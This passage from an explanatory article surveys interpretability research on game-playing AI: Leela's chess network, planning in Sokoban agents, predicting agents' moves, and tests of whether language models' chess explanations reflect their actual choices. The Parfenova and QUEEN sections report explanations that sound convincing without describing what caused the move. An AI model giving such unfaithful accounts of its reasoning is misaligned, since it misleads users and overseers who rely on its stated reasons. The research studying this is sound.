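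The steering shows that a preference for safety can change the move, but it is weaker evidence that this preference caused the error in each forgotten puzzle. With steering, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that it had never solved at any layer, where there was no earlier correct answer to restore. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so part of the gain probably came from making the network play more aggressively in general.

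The training target doesn't explain why the network fails on the forgotten puzzles. The network learns to match the share of visits that a search gives each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average. The full program also finds the solutions again if it searches for long enough.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull the boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. The game therefore rewards planning, and researchers have used it to test whether an agent can learn to plan without a built-in search procedure or simulator.

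Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied such an agent, DRC, which processes the board several times before each move. They first trained probes to find concepts that a plan would need, then watched plans take shape inside the network. When they altered those plans, the agent's behaviour changed. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time. The agent's learned method resembles a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal, along many paths at once. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues as further causal evidence of planning in Sokoban agents.

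If an agent has a plan, reading it should make the agent easier to predict. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using four agents that played Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned simulator. The other two were DRC and IMPALA, which doesn't plan. For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict its next five moves. They then tested the network on levels it hadn't seen, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five moves were.

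For MuZero, the predictor was right 40 percent of the time when it saw only the current position and move, and 87 percent when it also saw the line that MuZero's search had visited most. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, these figures would correspond to about 83 and 97 percent accuracy per move. The predictor still makes errors when it sees this line, partly because MuZero searches again at every move and can switch to a different line.

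For DRC and IMPALA, the internal numbers improved prediction only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that they may have helped because they contain plans, or simply because they describe the position in a form that is easier to learn from. A prediction test can't show which explanation is right. Bush and colleagues' interventions support the first explanation for DRC, although the second may also be true.

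The researchers also predicted the actions of DRC and IMPALA without reading their internal numbers. They trained a simulator of the game, ran the agent in it for five steps, and gave the results to the predictor. In their presentation, Chung and colleagues compare reading the internal numbers to reading an animal's brain activity, and using the simulator to placing the animal in an artificial world to see what it does. The simulator was almost perfect, and the predictions for DRC and IMPALA were better than the predictions based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans.

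A good simulation can therefore predict an agent's moves without explaining them. It runs the whole agent, so it works equally well whether or not the agent plans. An engineer may need only the simulation to predict whether a robot is about to enter a room, but would need more information to find out whether the robot is going there to fetch something.

Simulating an agent is a less reliable way to predict its actions when the simulator is inaccurate. Chung and colleagues made the simulator inaccurate in three ways: they used a much smaller network for it, cancelled a random quarter of the agent's moves in the real game, or displayed the agent's character up to one step from its true position. Predictions based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker generally lost less accuracy than predictions based on simulating the other agents. A plan can still show what an agent intends to do even if the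 agent is wrong about what will happen. In a faulty simulation, the agent may meet situations that never arise in the real game and react to them in unusual ways.

Plans were less reliable for predicting events. The researchers coloured one random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. With inaccurate simulators, neither approach was consistently better. With accurate ones, the internal numbers of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the blue square didn't affect the reward and the agents had learned to ignore it. The same could happen with an event that matters to people, if the agent's reward doesn't depend on it.

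### Explanations in words

A language model's explanation of its move can sound right without describing what caused the move. If an explanation contains the real reasons, it should help a reader work out which move was chosen. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, used this idea to test explanations of 200 chess endgame puzzles. The main explanations came from GPT-4.1-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model. Parfenova removed every direct mention of the chosen move, gave a second model the position and the remaining text, and asked it which move the text was about.

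When GPT-4.1-mini itself was the reader, it identified the chosen move 38 to 40 percent of the time. But it may simply have picked the same move again from the position. Parfenova checked for this on 50 of the puzzles with two other readers and several versions of the text. The table shows how often each reader identified the chosen move:

| What the reader received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
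| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation, move removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Once the move was removed from the explanations, they added so little that chance could account for it. However, the readers were weak. They gave a usable answer to these edited explanations less than half the time, and a strong chess player might have learned more from them.

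Explanations were also more convincing than accurate. In pawn endings, explanations that mentioned an expected theme, such as promoting a pawn, led GPT-4.1-mini to the chosen move 55 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the others. But the chosen move was correct in only 14 percent of cases with an expected theme and 11 percent without one. In rook endings, explanations with the expected theme accompanied correct moves slightly less often than those without it.

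In a further experiment, Parfenova measured the probability that another model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave to every legal move. In one version of the test, the correct move was among Qwen's top three in 42 percent of the puzzles when it saw only the position, but in 26 percent when it also saw an explanation from a different puzzle. Irrelevant reasoning can therefore change the probabilities a model gives to moves. But Qwen was reading GPT's explanations, so the result doesn't show that GPT's own choice depended on them.

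A direct way to test whether a model's explanation affects its move is to change the explanation while the model is still writing. Suppose a model writes "the bishop guards the corner, so the rook must move first" and then moves the rook. The tester could delete or reverse that sentence and let the model continue. If it still moves the rook every time, the sentence probably had no effect on the choice. The tester can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the order of the options. In Foster's experiment, Gemma always chose the first option in the list, so any strategic reason it gave would have been doubtful. Swapping the options would have shown that its choice depended on their order.

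Playing better chess doesn't remove the problem. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, a small language model connected to a Leela network. QUEEN writes an explanation, then its move, the continuation it expects and an evaluation of the position. In each round of training, it analysed the positions after its most promising moves, combined the results into one explanation and learned to write that explanation directly. Seven rounds raised its estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster. The paper rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201.

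Most of this strength seems to come from the Leela network. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026), the Leela network alone is rated 2987, while the language model without it is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Removing a part that the model was trained to use is a crude intervention, but the result shows that the language model depends heavily on the network. The network's preference for a move may therefore have causes that don't appear in the text.

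Bhaskar and colleagues judge the explanations by the strength of the moves, how well the model solves tactical puzzles and how coherent the text is. None of these measures shows whether the stated reasons produced the move. This may not matter much to a chess student. If QUEEN writes that promoting a pawn wins because the king can then take a rook, the student can check the continuation with Stockfish, and the explanation can be good chess advice even if it poorly describes how the model chose. But someone who wants to predict QUEEN's next mistake needs an accurate description of how it chooses.

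### Turning demonstrations into experiments

Watching an agent play is still a good way to find out what to test, because most users can't inspect a commercial model's internal numbers but can watch its games. The Spectator's remark about sensible openings and later blunders is a hypothesis about recall, drawn from a handful of exhibition games. A viewer who often saw Leela's network play a quiet move when a sacrifice would have won could have suspected a bias toward safe moves before examining the network's internals.

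A tester can turn play into an experiment by changing one thing, keeping the rest fixed and repeating the comparison. To test whether the model relies on recalled openings, the tester could collect 100 positions from popular openings and 100 from rare ones, matched for difficulty, and decide in advance what counts as a good move. If the model finds a good move in 80 percent of the popular positions and 60 percent of the rare ones, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tester could then try newly generated positions. If the model does no worse on these than on the rare openings, recalling openings probably helped it only at the start of the game.

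The same approach can show whether an internal mechanism matters in real games. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of Leela's network that stopped at different layers, starting from 200 opening positions. Removing the last layer lowered the full network's rating from 2268 to 1670, even though that layer is the one that discards the winning move in many forgotten puzzles. An engineer who had seen only those puzzles might have wanted to remove it.
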